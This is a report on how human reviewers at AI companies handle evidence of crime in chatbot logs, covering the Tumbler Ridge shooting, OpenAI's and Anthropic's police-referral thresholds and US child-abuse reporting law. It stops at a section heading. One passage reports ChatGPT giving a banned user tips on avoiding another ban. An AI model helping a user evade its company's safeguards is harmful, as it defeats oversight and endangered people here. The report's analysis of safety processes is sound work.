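# What human reviewers of AI conversation logs should do when they find evidence of a crime

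## Who reads AI conversations, and what evidence of crime do they come across?

The companies that run AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini store many of their users' conversations. Employees and contractors review a minority of these, either to catch misuse or to improve the chatbot's answers. Users tell chatbots things they would tell few people, so now and then a reviewer comes across a threat, a confession, an account of abuse or an illegal image. What the reviewer should do next is partly a question of law and partly one of judgement, and it depends on who the reviewer is, how much they can see and what they have found.

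Human reviewers were listening to voice assistant recordings before they were reading chatbot conversations. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, describes several press reports about this from 2019. Apple's contractors regularly heard very sensitive recordings from Siri users, and the company then had "no specific procedures to deal with sensitive recordings". Amazon had thousands of people transcribing clips from its Alexa speakers, and Microsoft's contractors often heard children whose Xbox consoles had turned on the microphone by accident.

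In this report, a reviewer is anyone who reads users' conversations with an AI system as part of their work. The term covers two very different jobs. Safety reviewers read a conversation because something in it looked like misuse. Raters grade or label the model's replies, and the company then trains the model on their judgements, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

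### From a flag to a safety reviewer

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation reaches a safety reviewer. Software scans what users write and do. It includes classifiers, which sort text into categories such as "violent threat", as well as blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of files already known to be illegal. When one of these tools picks up a signal, it flags the conversation or the whole account for a closer look, and a trained person then opens it.

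OpenAI says the reviewer sees the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time, because software can detect a worrying signal without identifying what the user meant. The reviewer decides whether the user has broken the rules or may be about to commit violence, and whether to dismiss the case or escalate it to someone with more authority or expertise. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality. It does not say whether they see a name or an email address, but the company can connect a chat with a person, since it closes the other accounts of a user it has banned and reports some users to the police. OpenAI also does not say who employs the reviewers, whom it calls only "trained personnel".

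What safety reviewers find depends heavily on what their employer tells them to look for. OpenAI's investigators once concentrated on fraud, foreign influence campaigns and, because the law required it, child exploitation. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it did not see how widespread disturbing conversations had become. To detect illegal images of children, OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a child-protection organisation, and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for such images online, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025).

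Flags can also arrive faster than people can read them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. One former reviewer felt she was reading people's diaries for a living.

### From a sample to a rater

Raters read conversations that the company draws from ordinary traffic, whether or not they contain warning signs, to check whether the chatbot answered well. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the technology news site 404 Media that draws on leaked documents, describes this work at OpenAI, which has hired hundreds of contractors to do it. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads a real user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and rates and criticises several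 of ChatGPT's replies. Among other things, OpenAI wants replies that flatter the user less. Cox notes that this work is separate from the safety review that OpenAI has announced publicly.

The dashboard hides the username, but it sometimes shows a "user memories summary" above the prompt, which outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for and may include roughly where they live. OpenAI uses a filter to remove personal details before contractors read the conversations, and it concedes that the filter misses some. Some of the users whose prompts Cox saw had asked ChatGPT not to tell anyone.

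A rater who reads an alarming sentence usually has less information than a safety reviewer would. The rater may have only one conversation and a few lines of background, without the user's name or earlier conversations. A guide for OpenAI's raters that Cox saw instructs them to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. But raters come across such material by chance, and their expertise may be in an unrelated field. A freelancer who spoke to Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, rates real, anonymised chats from products such as Meta AI and ChatGPT in blocks of about 30 minutes, mostly for $17 to $20 an hour. If a user has asked for a cover letter, she checks that it draws on the right experience, is grammatical and has the right tone.

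Other companies also have people review conversations. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, confirmed that people review conversations from users who have switched on the relevant setting, after account identifiers are removed. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about the practice, OpenAI did not answer, but it pointed to a help page after the article was published.

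### What raters say they have seen

In August 2025 Business Insider published interviews with four people who had found work rating conversations for Meta through Alignerr and Outlier, two platforms that recruit people to train AI. Shibu (2025) reports in *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* that the workers repeatedly saw chats with the user's name, phone number, email address, gender and hobbies. Sometimes the user had typed these in, and in other cases Meta had placed them beside the chat. One worker, who reviewed thousands of chats a week, estimated that more than half contained personal information. Two had seen selfies from users in the United States and India, and Smith adds that users also sent explicit photographs.

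Meta did not deny any of this. A spokesperson told Smith that the company limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle personal information. The spokesperson said contractors may see some personal information when working on projects that tailor the chatbot to individual users, and that anyone who shares or misuses it breaks Meta's rules.

The evidence is thin in one respect, because every article about the episode relies on the same four people, and "more than half" is one worker's impression of their own tasks. It also concerns privacy far more than crime. OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025), an entry in its list of AI incidents, treats the episode as a breach of privacy rights. The evidence is still relevant to crime, because a rater who can see a name and phone number next to a confession can act on it alone, for good or ill, unlike a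 rater who sees only an anonymous prompt. A rater who opens an explicit photograph of a stranger may also be unable to tell the person's age.

Business Insider (2025) interviewed more than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and reported that some had encountered AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or video of children. Twelve said they had dealt with sexually explicit material, and Republic World's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Faces New Controversy* specifies that this included users' requests for CSAM. Some of the explicit material came from a project described in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI faced internal controversy over ‘Project Rabbit’*, in which employees transcribed users' sexual conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. One former employee called the result "basically audio porn".

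Several workers felt they were eavesdropping on people who, as one told Business Insider, "clearly didn't understand that there's people on the other end". Tangermann, in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users*, also quotes a former worker who quit over the amount of upsetting material.

The count of twelve out of thirty-odd workers doesn't measure how common such discoveries are, because reporters interview only people who are willing to talk. The twelve are also those who saw any explicit material, and presumably fewer of them saw CSAM. The interviews do establish that people whose job was to improve a chatbot saw requests for such material. Tangermann also notes that xAI filed no reports for 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American body that receives companies' reports of CSAM, although OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported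 AI-made material to it. That looks bad for xAI, but the workers' story came out in September 2025, and the lack of reports for 2024 doesn't show what the company did with anything its staff found later.

Tangermann quotes no reply from xAI. The closest thing to a reply came in January 2026, during a later controversy over Grok, when Musk and his social network X made statements that did not mention the workers. Musk wrote that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it. X added that it removes CSAM, permanently suspends the accounts involved and works with the police where necessary, the Californian broadcaster KEYT reported.

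Contractors who rate images for Microsoft's chatbot Copilot give a similar account in *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts* (Cox, 2026). They see the user's request, the uploaded photograph with faces visible, and two edited versions, and they choose the better edit. Microsoft tells them to trust their gut reaction. Many of the requests are sexual and involve real women who the contractors suspect did not consent. One contractor reported a prompt that seemed intended to produce a lewd image of a group of young girls. Microsoft pays the contractors to compare the images, not to flag anything. Microsoft replied that it uses customer data as its terms of use describe, both to improve its products and to enforce its code of conduct (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Microsoft Copilot Prompts Are Read by Human Contractors*, 2026).

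### How the findings differ

"Evidence of a crime" covers discoveries that call for very different responses. They differ in four ways, each illustrated below with imaginary users.

An image can be illegal in itself, but text seldom is. Suppose a user attaches a photograph and writes, "A man online sent me this picture of a kid. Am I in trouble for having it?" The question is innocent, but if the photograph is CSAM, the file is contraband, and a reviewer who saves a copy as proof may commit an offence. If a user writes, "I ran the cash through my brother's shop so the tax office wouldn't see it", that could be a confession, a boast or a line of dialogue, and nobody commits a crime by reading it. The xAI accounts involve both kinds of material, since a typed request for an illegal picture is only text, but a worker who opens the model's output has the picture on the screen.

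The evidence also differs in whether someone can still prevent the crime. A phone call might be enough when a user writes, "He finishes his shift at six and I'll be waiting by his car with the gun." A supervisor can take a day to think about "I was driving the car that hit the cyclist in March, and nobody knows," because it is too late to prevent the crash. The hard cases are past crimes that people tend to repeat, such as domestic violence or child abuse, because a confession is also a warning that the person may do it again soon.

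How a report would affect the user depends on their part in the crime. A user who writes "I've been selling my grandmother's painkillers" is the offender, and a report exposes them to punishment, deservedly if the statement is true. A user who writes "He choked me again last night, do I need a doctor?" is a victim. She may have reasons for not having called the police, and a police visit could put her in more danger from the man who hurt her. A user who writes "One of the carers at Dad's home hits the residents, I've seen her do it" is a witness. The accused carer is not part of the conversation, so the reviewer has only the user's account.

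The last distinction is between evidence that reviewers were assigned to look for and evidence they find by chance. A safety reviewer who opens a chat that software flagged for violence, and reads "Which entrance to the courthouse has no guard in the morning?", has found the kind of thing the company assigned them to look for. A rater who is checking the tone of a cover letter, and reads "Leave out the warehouse job, I quit after I set the fire there", has found it by chance. Medical researchers call this an incidental finding, meaning one that matters to someone's welfare but lies outside the purpose of the work that produced it. Safety reviewers can make incidental findings too, for example when they open a conversation flagged for violence and find evidence of tax fraud.

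A suicidal message such as "I've written the letters and I won't be here on Sunday" is as urgent as anything a reviewer will read, because a person may be about to die, but it is generally not evidence of a crime. Most countries no longer punish attempted suicide, and there is no offender to report. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people, but it describes different responses for users at risk of harming themselves. The chatbot offers local crisis lines and, in the most serious cases, directs the user to emergency help, and the company may alert the parents of a teenager whose account they have linked to their own. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar option for adults, who can name a friend or relative for the company to notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious concern. A conversation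 can be both an emergency and evidence of a crime if the user means to kill someone else first, or if it reveals that another person is urging the user to die, which many countries treat as an offence.

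## How do AI companies decide whether to call the police?

A safety reviewer who reads a threat normally escalates the case to people with more authority, who decide whether the company should make a referral, meaning a report to the police or another outside body. In the best-known case, OpenAI decided in June 2025 not to report a user who, eight months later, carried out one of the worst mass shootings in Canadian history.

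### The Tumbler Ridge case

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account. The reason was "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR.

About a dozen employees then discussed what to do, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. The managers decided not to. OpenAI closed the account, and a spokeswoman later told the Journal that the user's activity did not meet the company's threshold for a referral.

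Van Rootselaar opened a second account and kept talking to ChatGPT. OpenAI says it didn't know about this account until after the shooting. The chatbot gave her tips on avoiding another ban, according to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), which draws on a *Mother Jones* investigation.

The police say that Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home on 10 February 2026. She then killed five students and a staff member at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and wounded about two dozen other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force, after learning of the attack.

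OpenAI had only some of the relevant information. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), an Al Jazeera article reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, reports that American authorities charged a man in Washington State in October 2026 with conspiring with her to plan the attack. A chatbot company can't search a home, ask a school about a student, or see what someone does on other platforms. The police can at least try, which is one reason to refer a case that still looks uncertain from the conversation alone. Nobody knows whether the police would have stopped this attack.

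In a letter published in the town's newspaper in April 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary "and yet grossly insufficient". In February, Eby had asked for a single national threshold at which AI companies must alert the authorities. Around the same time, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, told OpenAI that the government would make changes itself if the company did not change its safety rules very quickly.

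### Who made the decision?

OpenAI says it flagged and closed the first account, did not tell the police, and missed the second account. The Wall Street Journal reported the debate among OpenAI's staff. The victims' lawyers allege much more, which OpenAI disputes.

On 2 September 2026, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty complaints against OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco. They allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team concluded that the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the RCMP. They say that the global affairs team then overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads that team, which handles public relations and policy. One complaint alleges that Lehane or a subordinate made the decision and that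 Altman approved it, but only "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes this but does not know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision or that the investigators reported to Lehane. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him and set the standards for referrals together, and that political and public relations concerns play no part.

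Kwon specifically denies the claim about Lehane but, in the remarks Bond quotes, doesn't say who made the decision or whether the investigators recommended a referral. The Journal also reports that staff wanted to call the police and managers refused, which supports the plaintiffs on that point. The Decoder's summary of that reporting doesn't mention Lehane or a fear of bad publicity, so for now that part of the story rests on the complaints.

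It is also hard to say whether the decision was unreasonable when OpenAI made it. Its staff did not know in June what would happen in February, and many people who write about guns never shoot anyone. Much depends on what the messages said, but British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province has sued the company in California. A later section discusses whether a company can owe victims a warning.

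Nobody disputes that people who had read the conversations raised the alarm and that the company still made no report. A reviewer who escalates a case therefore cannot be sure that anyone will refer it to the police.

### OpenAI's test for a referral

OpenAI has worded its test slightly differently over time. The spokeswoman gave the Journal the version that the company had applied to Van Rootselaar. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months after the company banned her, contains another. The third is in OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety, published within about a week of Altman's letter.

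| Version | What the case must involve | What OpenAI then does |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025, as the spokeswoman described it after the shooting | "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | Reports it to the police |
| August 2025 | "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | "may refer it to law enforcement" |
| April 2026 | "imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | "we notify law enforcement" |

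The latest version of OpenAI's statement makes a firmer commitment, replacing "may refer" with "notify". It also drops the words "serious physical". That is weak evidence that OpenAI now reports lesser harms, because the same statement reserves deeper investigation for signs of "potentially serious, real-world harm", so the shorter phrase may just be looser drafting.

The larger change is in how explicit a user has to be. OpenAI now says its criteria are flexible because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing in a conversation with ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks about shotguns for a week and then writes, "They'll stop laughing soon." That message names no victim, weapon or date, so an investigator using a checklist that required all three could not refer the case. The April 2026 criteria allow a referral if the rest of the conversation makes the danger credible.

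OpenAI still requires the danger to be imminent but doesn't define the word in either post. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after the flag. Someone who takes "imminent" to mean hours or days could decline to report a case like hers to the police, even if the other criteria are flexible.

Some outside proposals set a higher bar for referral than OpenAI's current test. The Social Science Research Council's policy report *Between 988 and 911* recommends referrals for threats that are credible, specific and imminent. If "specific" means that the user must identify a victim or a plan, the shotgun user above would not qualify. A company that drops this requirement will catch some plots it would otherwise miss, but will also send the police to more people who were only angry.

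### From the flag to the referral

OpenAI's process has four tiers. The user from the previous section who asked, "Which entrance to the courthouse has no guard in the morning?" can serve as an example.

Software checks the conversations first. A single question might not stand out, but OpenAI's systems also look for patterns within a long conversation and across several conversations. If the same user has spent two weeks writing angrily about a judge, the software is more likely to flag the account.

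A trained reviewer then reads the question in context. The reviewer can dismiss the flag if the user works at the courthouse and is drafting a complaint about security, but should escalate if the earlier messages are about the judge's car and daily routine.

The third tier is a deeper investigation, which OpenAI reserves for a small share of cases. Investigators assess the overall risk using what OpenAI calls "structured criteria", and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult cases. OpenAI's statement doesn't list the criteria, but criteria of this kind are usually a fixed set of questions, which makes two investigators with the same file more likely to reach the same answer.

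In the last tier, OpenAI notifies the police if the investigators conclude that the user poses an imminent and credible risk to the judge.

Banning a user is a separate decision with a lower threshold. OpenAI bans users who break its rules on violence, and most of these cases involve only the company and the user, who can appeal. Van Rootselaar's messages were serious enough for a ban, but the managers did not think they were serious enough to call the police.

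Banning a user without referring them to the police has a serious weakness. A ban alerts the user that someone has noticed, and it ends the conversations in which the company might have seen the danger grow. OpenAI says it tries to stop banned users from opening new accounts, but it failed to stop Van Rootselaar. If a user is banned without a referral and comes back unnoticed, nobody is watching them. The company can hardly keep serving someone who may be planning a shooting, but investigators who are unsure about a referral should not assume that the ban has dealt with the danger.

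OpenAI has since added some steps between doing nothing and calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026 the company has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account over violence. In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a conversation in which a user seems fixated on violence, and that the company might temporarily suspend the account if this happens repeatedly. A parent can find out things that a reviewer can't, such as whether there is a gun in the house, but the alert works only for teenagers with linked accounts.

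### Users who may harm themselves

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement", because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

OpenAI soon made a partial exception for teenagers. When it introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said it could notify parents, and potentially the police, if a teenager's conversations showed signs of self-harm, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. For adults, the April 2026 statement neither repeats nor withdraws the 2025 rule, and it mentions the police only in connection with harm to others. The rule therefore probably still holds for adults, although OpenAI has left room to change it.

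Reviewers can't always separate the risk of suicide from the risk of violence against others. Van Rootselaar killed herself after killing eight other people. If a user writes about dying and killing others, the reviewer should escalate the conversation as a threat to other people.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic reported two users of its chatbot Claude to the police within about six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases, based on press reports.

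On a Friday afternoon in August, a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account. The man told The San Francisco Standard, a local news site, that he had been joking. When the Standard published its story on 4 September, the police had not arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson told the site that this was "our safeguards process working as intended".

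The second user was a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Early one Saturday she told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and human reviewers read them because they were severe. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the company judged the threat credible and told the police. Deputies arrested the woman at home, and she faced a second-degree felony charge under Florida law for threatening violence in writing. The sheriff says she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

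Both users named a target and claimed to have a gun, so the decision to escalate was comparatively easy, whatever they intended. We can learn little from these cases about how Anthropic handles a user who, like Van Rootselaar, describes violent scenes without announcing a plan. In the San Francisco case, Anthropic was also reporting a threat against its own chief executive, and most employers would call the police about that. The Florida case is better evidence of what the company does when strangers are in danger.

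In the San Francisco case, more than three days passed between the messages and the report, which is a long time if a man with a rifle really is about to attack. The delay may have come from the weekend, slow flagging or a long discussion about whether he was serious. Brinsa doesn't object to either referral, and points out that days after the August messages, guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. He objects that Anthropic's policies set out what the company may do, but not who decides, how quickly, or what threshold they apply.

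Daniel Boguslaw, an investigative reporter, gives a more hostile account in the American Prospect. He writes that Anthropic's security department tracks people it considers threatening through a "person-of-interest process" and routinely reports threats to police departments around the country. He calls this a "pre-crime" approach and connects it with the company's monitoring of activists who oppose rapid AI development. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Much of what he describes is ordinary corporate security, unrelated to reading users' conversations. But the San Francisco case involved both, and a company that reviews threats against itself has an obvious reason to err on the side of calling the police.

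### What the police receive

Anthropic reported the San Francisco user but refused to show the police his messages, citing its internal policy. Boguslaw sees this as accusing someone and then withholding the evidence. The company's approach is defensible because it warns the police quickly and leaves them to seek the conversation through a legal process. But officers then have to decide how to approach a possibly armed man based on a company's summary, and they can't tell from it whether he sounded like he was joking.

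OpenAI told the FBI about a user in Brazil, and the FBI passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The Brazilian authorities accused the user, a 36-year-old farmer, of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the farmer had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see what he was responding to. The replies might have shown that he was using ChatGPT to write a story, or they might have strengthened the case against him.

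A reviewer who writes up a case should distinguish quotations from their own interpretation and note what is missing, because the police may have no other information. A later section covers what a company may lawfully disclose.

### Other AI companies and social media

Google's privacy policy lets the company share personal information outside Google when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to protect the safety of its users or the public. Meta has long said that Facebook works with the police when it believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm or a direct threat to public safety. In January 2026, X promised to work with the police on cases involving child sexual abuse material. These broad permissions allow a company to make a referral but give a reviewer little help in deciding which conversations to refer.

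Social media platforms have faced this problem for longer than chatbot companies. Meta's rule for Facebook, like OpenAI's test, depends on whether the danger is real and physical. Facebook went further than OpenAI on suicide. In 2017 it began using software to look for posts by people who might be about to kill themselves, and its reviewers could ask the emergency services to check on them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in November 2018 that this had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. This precedent was public when OpenAI chose in 2025 not to send the police to suicidal users.

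A conversation with a chatbot, however, has no audience. Friends, classmates or the intended victim may see a threat on Facebook and report it, whereas the company may be the only one able to notice a threat made to a chatbot. That makes a missed threat more dangerous, but people confide in chatbots because of the same privacy, so a referral to the police feels more like a betrayal. Jenin Younes, a civil liberties lawyer, told Al Jazeera that forcing companies to build a surveillance system would probably be "a bridge too far for me". Younes also found it hard to dismiss the worry that AI gives people information that could help them commit mass killings.

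### The route open to a rater

All of this happens after software has flagged a conversation. A rater may find a threat in a conversation that software hasn't flagged, and OpenAI doesn't mention raters in its description of its four tiers. The leaked guide tells raters to escalate safety concerns, but the dashboard hides the username. Before the company could refer the user to the police, someone there would have to match the task to an account, and a safety reviewer would then need to read the rest of the user's conversations.

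This could take time that a potential victim doesn't have, especially if the conversation was already days old when the rater opened it. Raters who find work through an outside platform may face another delay if the first person to receive their message works for the platform and can't see the user's account either. A rater also can't tell whether the software has already flagged the conversation, but it would be a mistake to assume that it has, since a duplicate report takes only a few minutes of someone's time.

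### How often companies call the police

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or more than two a day. Rijo notes that the company didn't say which countries or agencies received them, how many concerned threats to particular people, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it had made in earlier quarters. Without an earlier figure, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it began to report more users after Tumbler Ridge.

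OpenAI said the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news stories, one about the Brazilian farmer and the other about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The farmer left custody on 13 August after 54 days, so the police must have arrested him around 20 June, which means OpenAI's tip came before the quarter that the figure covers. Two examples are also weak evidence, because a company can choose its successes and leave out the users who turned out to be harmless.

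According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments sent the company 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, asking for a user's data because they believed someone was in danger. In the previous six months, OpenAI received 10 such requests and disclosed data in response to only one of those 10. The periods don't match exactly, but these numbers are far smaller than 200 referrals in three months. When OpenAI and the police are in touch about a possible danger, OpenAI seems to be the one that usually initiates contact.

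OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 for every threat it referred to the police in a period of similar length. American law requires the company to report this material, and software can recognise many of the files, whereas a person usually has to judge a threat.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The reports are supposed to include anonymised examples and "relevant data", but Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. The most useful information would be the number of cases that reach each tier, the number that investigators consider but don't refer to the police, and what the police found when they followed up the referrals. Tim Marple, who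 worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the only people who examine AI companies' safety systems are those who profit from them. He wants the law to require companies to report violent threats.

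## What does the law require when the finding is child sexual abuse?

American law gives companies much less discretion over child sexual abuse than over threats of violence. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, a company that learns of an apparent offence must report it to NCMEC through the online CyberTipline. The statute uses the older term "child pornography" for CSAM.

### Who has to report?

The duty falls on a "provider", which the U.S. Code (2022) defines as a company that runs an electronic communication service or a remote computing service. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as email does. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public on the company's computers. Congress wrote these definitions in the 1980s, and a chatbot doesn't fit the first one well because the user isn't exchanging messages with another person.

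Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two specialists in digital surveillance, argue that AI companies provide at least a remote computing service, and that a prompt counts as a communication even though no second person receives it. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society summarises their argument (Stanford CIS, 2026). AI companies behave as if the reporting duty applies to them. OpenAI files reports, and xAI has written to a senator about "our obligations under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A". Being providers also benefits the companies, because Congress protects providers and their staff from prosecution when they handle illegal images in order to report them.

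An individual reviewer is not a provider, so Section 2258A gives them no personal duty to report, and only the company can be fined for failing to do so. A reviewer who is also a mandated reporter, such as a teacher who rates conversations in the evenings, may have a separate duty, which the next section covers.

### When does the company know?

A provider has to report "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of facts that point to an offence. Congress didn't define actual knowledge, but in ordinary legal usage it means that someone is aware of the facts, not just that a more careful company would have discovered them.

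Congress also stated that providers do not have to monitor users, read their messages or scan for illegal material, so a company that never looks will rarely have anything to report. Congress left this gap partly on purpose, because forcing companies to search could turn them into agents of the police (a later section explains the consequences). Most large AI companies scan voluntarily.

When a safety reviewer employed by the company opens a file and recognises CSAM, the company almost certainly has actual knowledge of it. It is less clear whether the company has that knowledge when a contractor finds the file. Under agency law, a company is usually treated as knowing what its employees and agents learn at work if it is relevant to their duties. OpenAI tells raters to escalate safety concerns, which makes it easier to argue that what they see is relevant. The argument is weaker for a freelancer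 who works for an outside platform and is told only to rate the tone of a cover letter.

The doubt disappears once the contractor's message reaches someone at the AI company who handles safety. The company would be unwise to rely on any delay before then, but it probably wouldn't be fined for it, since the fines apply only to a provider that "knowingly and willfully" fails to report. A message could sit in a subcontractor's inbox for a week without anyone breaking section 2258A. That delay may put a child at considerable risk, so the company should give raters a direct route to its own safety staff.

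### Which offences trigger a report?

Until 2024, the list covered only offences involving CSAM, such as making, sharing or possessing it. The U.S. Congress's *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), usually called the REPORT Act, added the sex trafficking of a minor and enticement. Enticement means using the internet or another means of communication to persuade, or try to persuade, someone under 18 to take part in illegal sexual activity. The Act also raised the fines and made companies keep the evidence for longer.

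| | Before May 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|
| How long the company must preserve what it reported | 90 days | 1 year |
| Maximum fine for a first failure to report | $150,000 | $850,000, or $600,000 if the provider has under 100 million monthly users |
| Maximum fine for a later failure | $300,000 | $1,000,000, or $850,000 if the provider has under 100 million monthly users |

The new offences matter for chatbots because a user can reveal them in words alone. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* records 158% more reports of enticement than in 2024, and 323% more of child sex trafficking. NCMEC attributes part of the rise to the REPORT Act, so the figures don't show how much more common the crimes themselves became.

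The violation only has to be "apparent". A reviewer doesn't need to have proof that would satisfy a court, or even to know who committed the offence. A provider may also report signs that someone is planning or about to commit a CSAM offence, but it doesn't have to.

### Four findings

The user in the first section uploaded a picture that a man online had sent and was worried about it. If the picture is CSAM, the company must report it even if the user has done nothing wrong, because the man who sent it has apparently committed an offence. The report should include the user's question, or the police may mistake the user for a collector. A sexual picture that a teenager took of herself also counts as CSAM. Ordinary nudity, such as a toddler in the bath, generally doesn't, because the federal definition requires sexually explicit conduct, which includes a lascivious display of the genitals.

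A realistic AI-generated image of child sexual abuse triggers the duty to report, so the reviewer doesn't have to work out whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated. Federal law treats an image as child pornography if it is indistinguishable from a picture of a real child in a sexual act, or if someone has altered a picture of an identifiable child to show that child in a sexual act. A defendant can sometimes argue at trial that no real child was involved, but not if the image shows an identifiable child.

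The duty is doubtful for images that nobody would mistake for a photograph, such as cartoons. Prosecutors can use a different law, section 1466A, against obscene pictures of child abuse even if the child is fictional. *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?*, an article by the law firm Traverse Legal, describes a 2025 Wisconsin ruling in the case of a man named Anderegg, who had allegedly made such pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion. The court let the charges of producing and distributing them go ahead but dismissed the charge of possessing them in private. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) also warns that the Constitution limits prosecutions over computer-generated images.

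An earlier reporting law, the U.S. Code's *Reporting of child pornography by electronic communication service providers*, included section 1466A in its list, but Congress has since removed that section. As a result, section 2258A doesn't clearly require a company to report an obscene cartoon, though the company can.

A purely written sexual story about a child does not by itself trigger the duty to report, because the federal definition of child pornography covers only visual material. The company may still ban the user, and a reviewer should escalate the story if it seems to describe a real child. For example, a story that names a pupil in the user's class and describes the route she walks home may be evidence of actual or planned abuse.

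A typed request for a picture is harder to classify. Federal law punishes attempts and also punishes soliciting CSAM, but it is unclear whether someone can "solicit" an image from a machine. xAI workers interviewed by Business Insider described requests of this kind. Companies report some of these requests, especially when the user has also uploaded a photograph to be altered.

When a user describes contact with a real child, the company's duty to report depends on whether the message describes an apparent crime on a federal list. Suppose a user writes, "She's 13, we met on a game, and I've talked her into coming to my hotel on Saturday". If the rest of the conversation makes the sexual purpose clear, the message describes apparent enticement, and the company must report it. A confession such as "I abused my nephew last summer" may be just as serious, but it doesn't clearly trigger the duty.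 Sexual abuse at home is usually a crime under state law, and it isn't on the federal list unless the abuser also made images, paid for sex with the child or used the internet to entice him.

A reviewer shouldn't try to settle this. The user may still have access to the nephew, and the missing detail could be in another conversation that the reviewer can't see. OpenAI reports both CSAM and "child endangerment" to NCMEC, which suggests that it doesn't limit its reports to images. When the listed offences don't cover a case, the company needs another legal basis for sharing the conversation, which a later section discusses.

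### Why a reviewer should not copy the image

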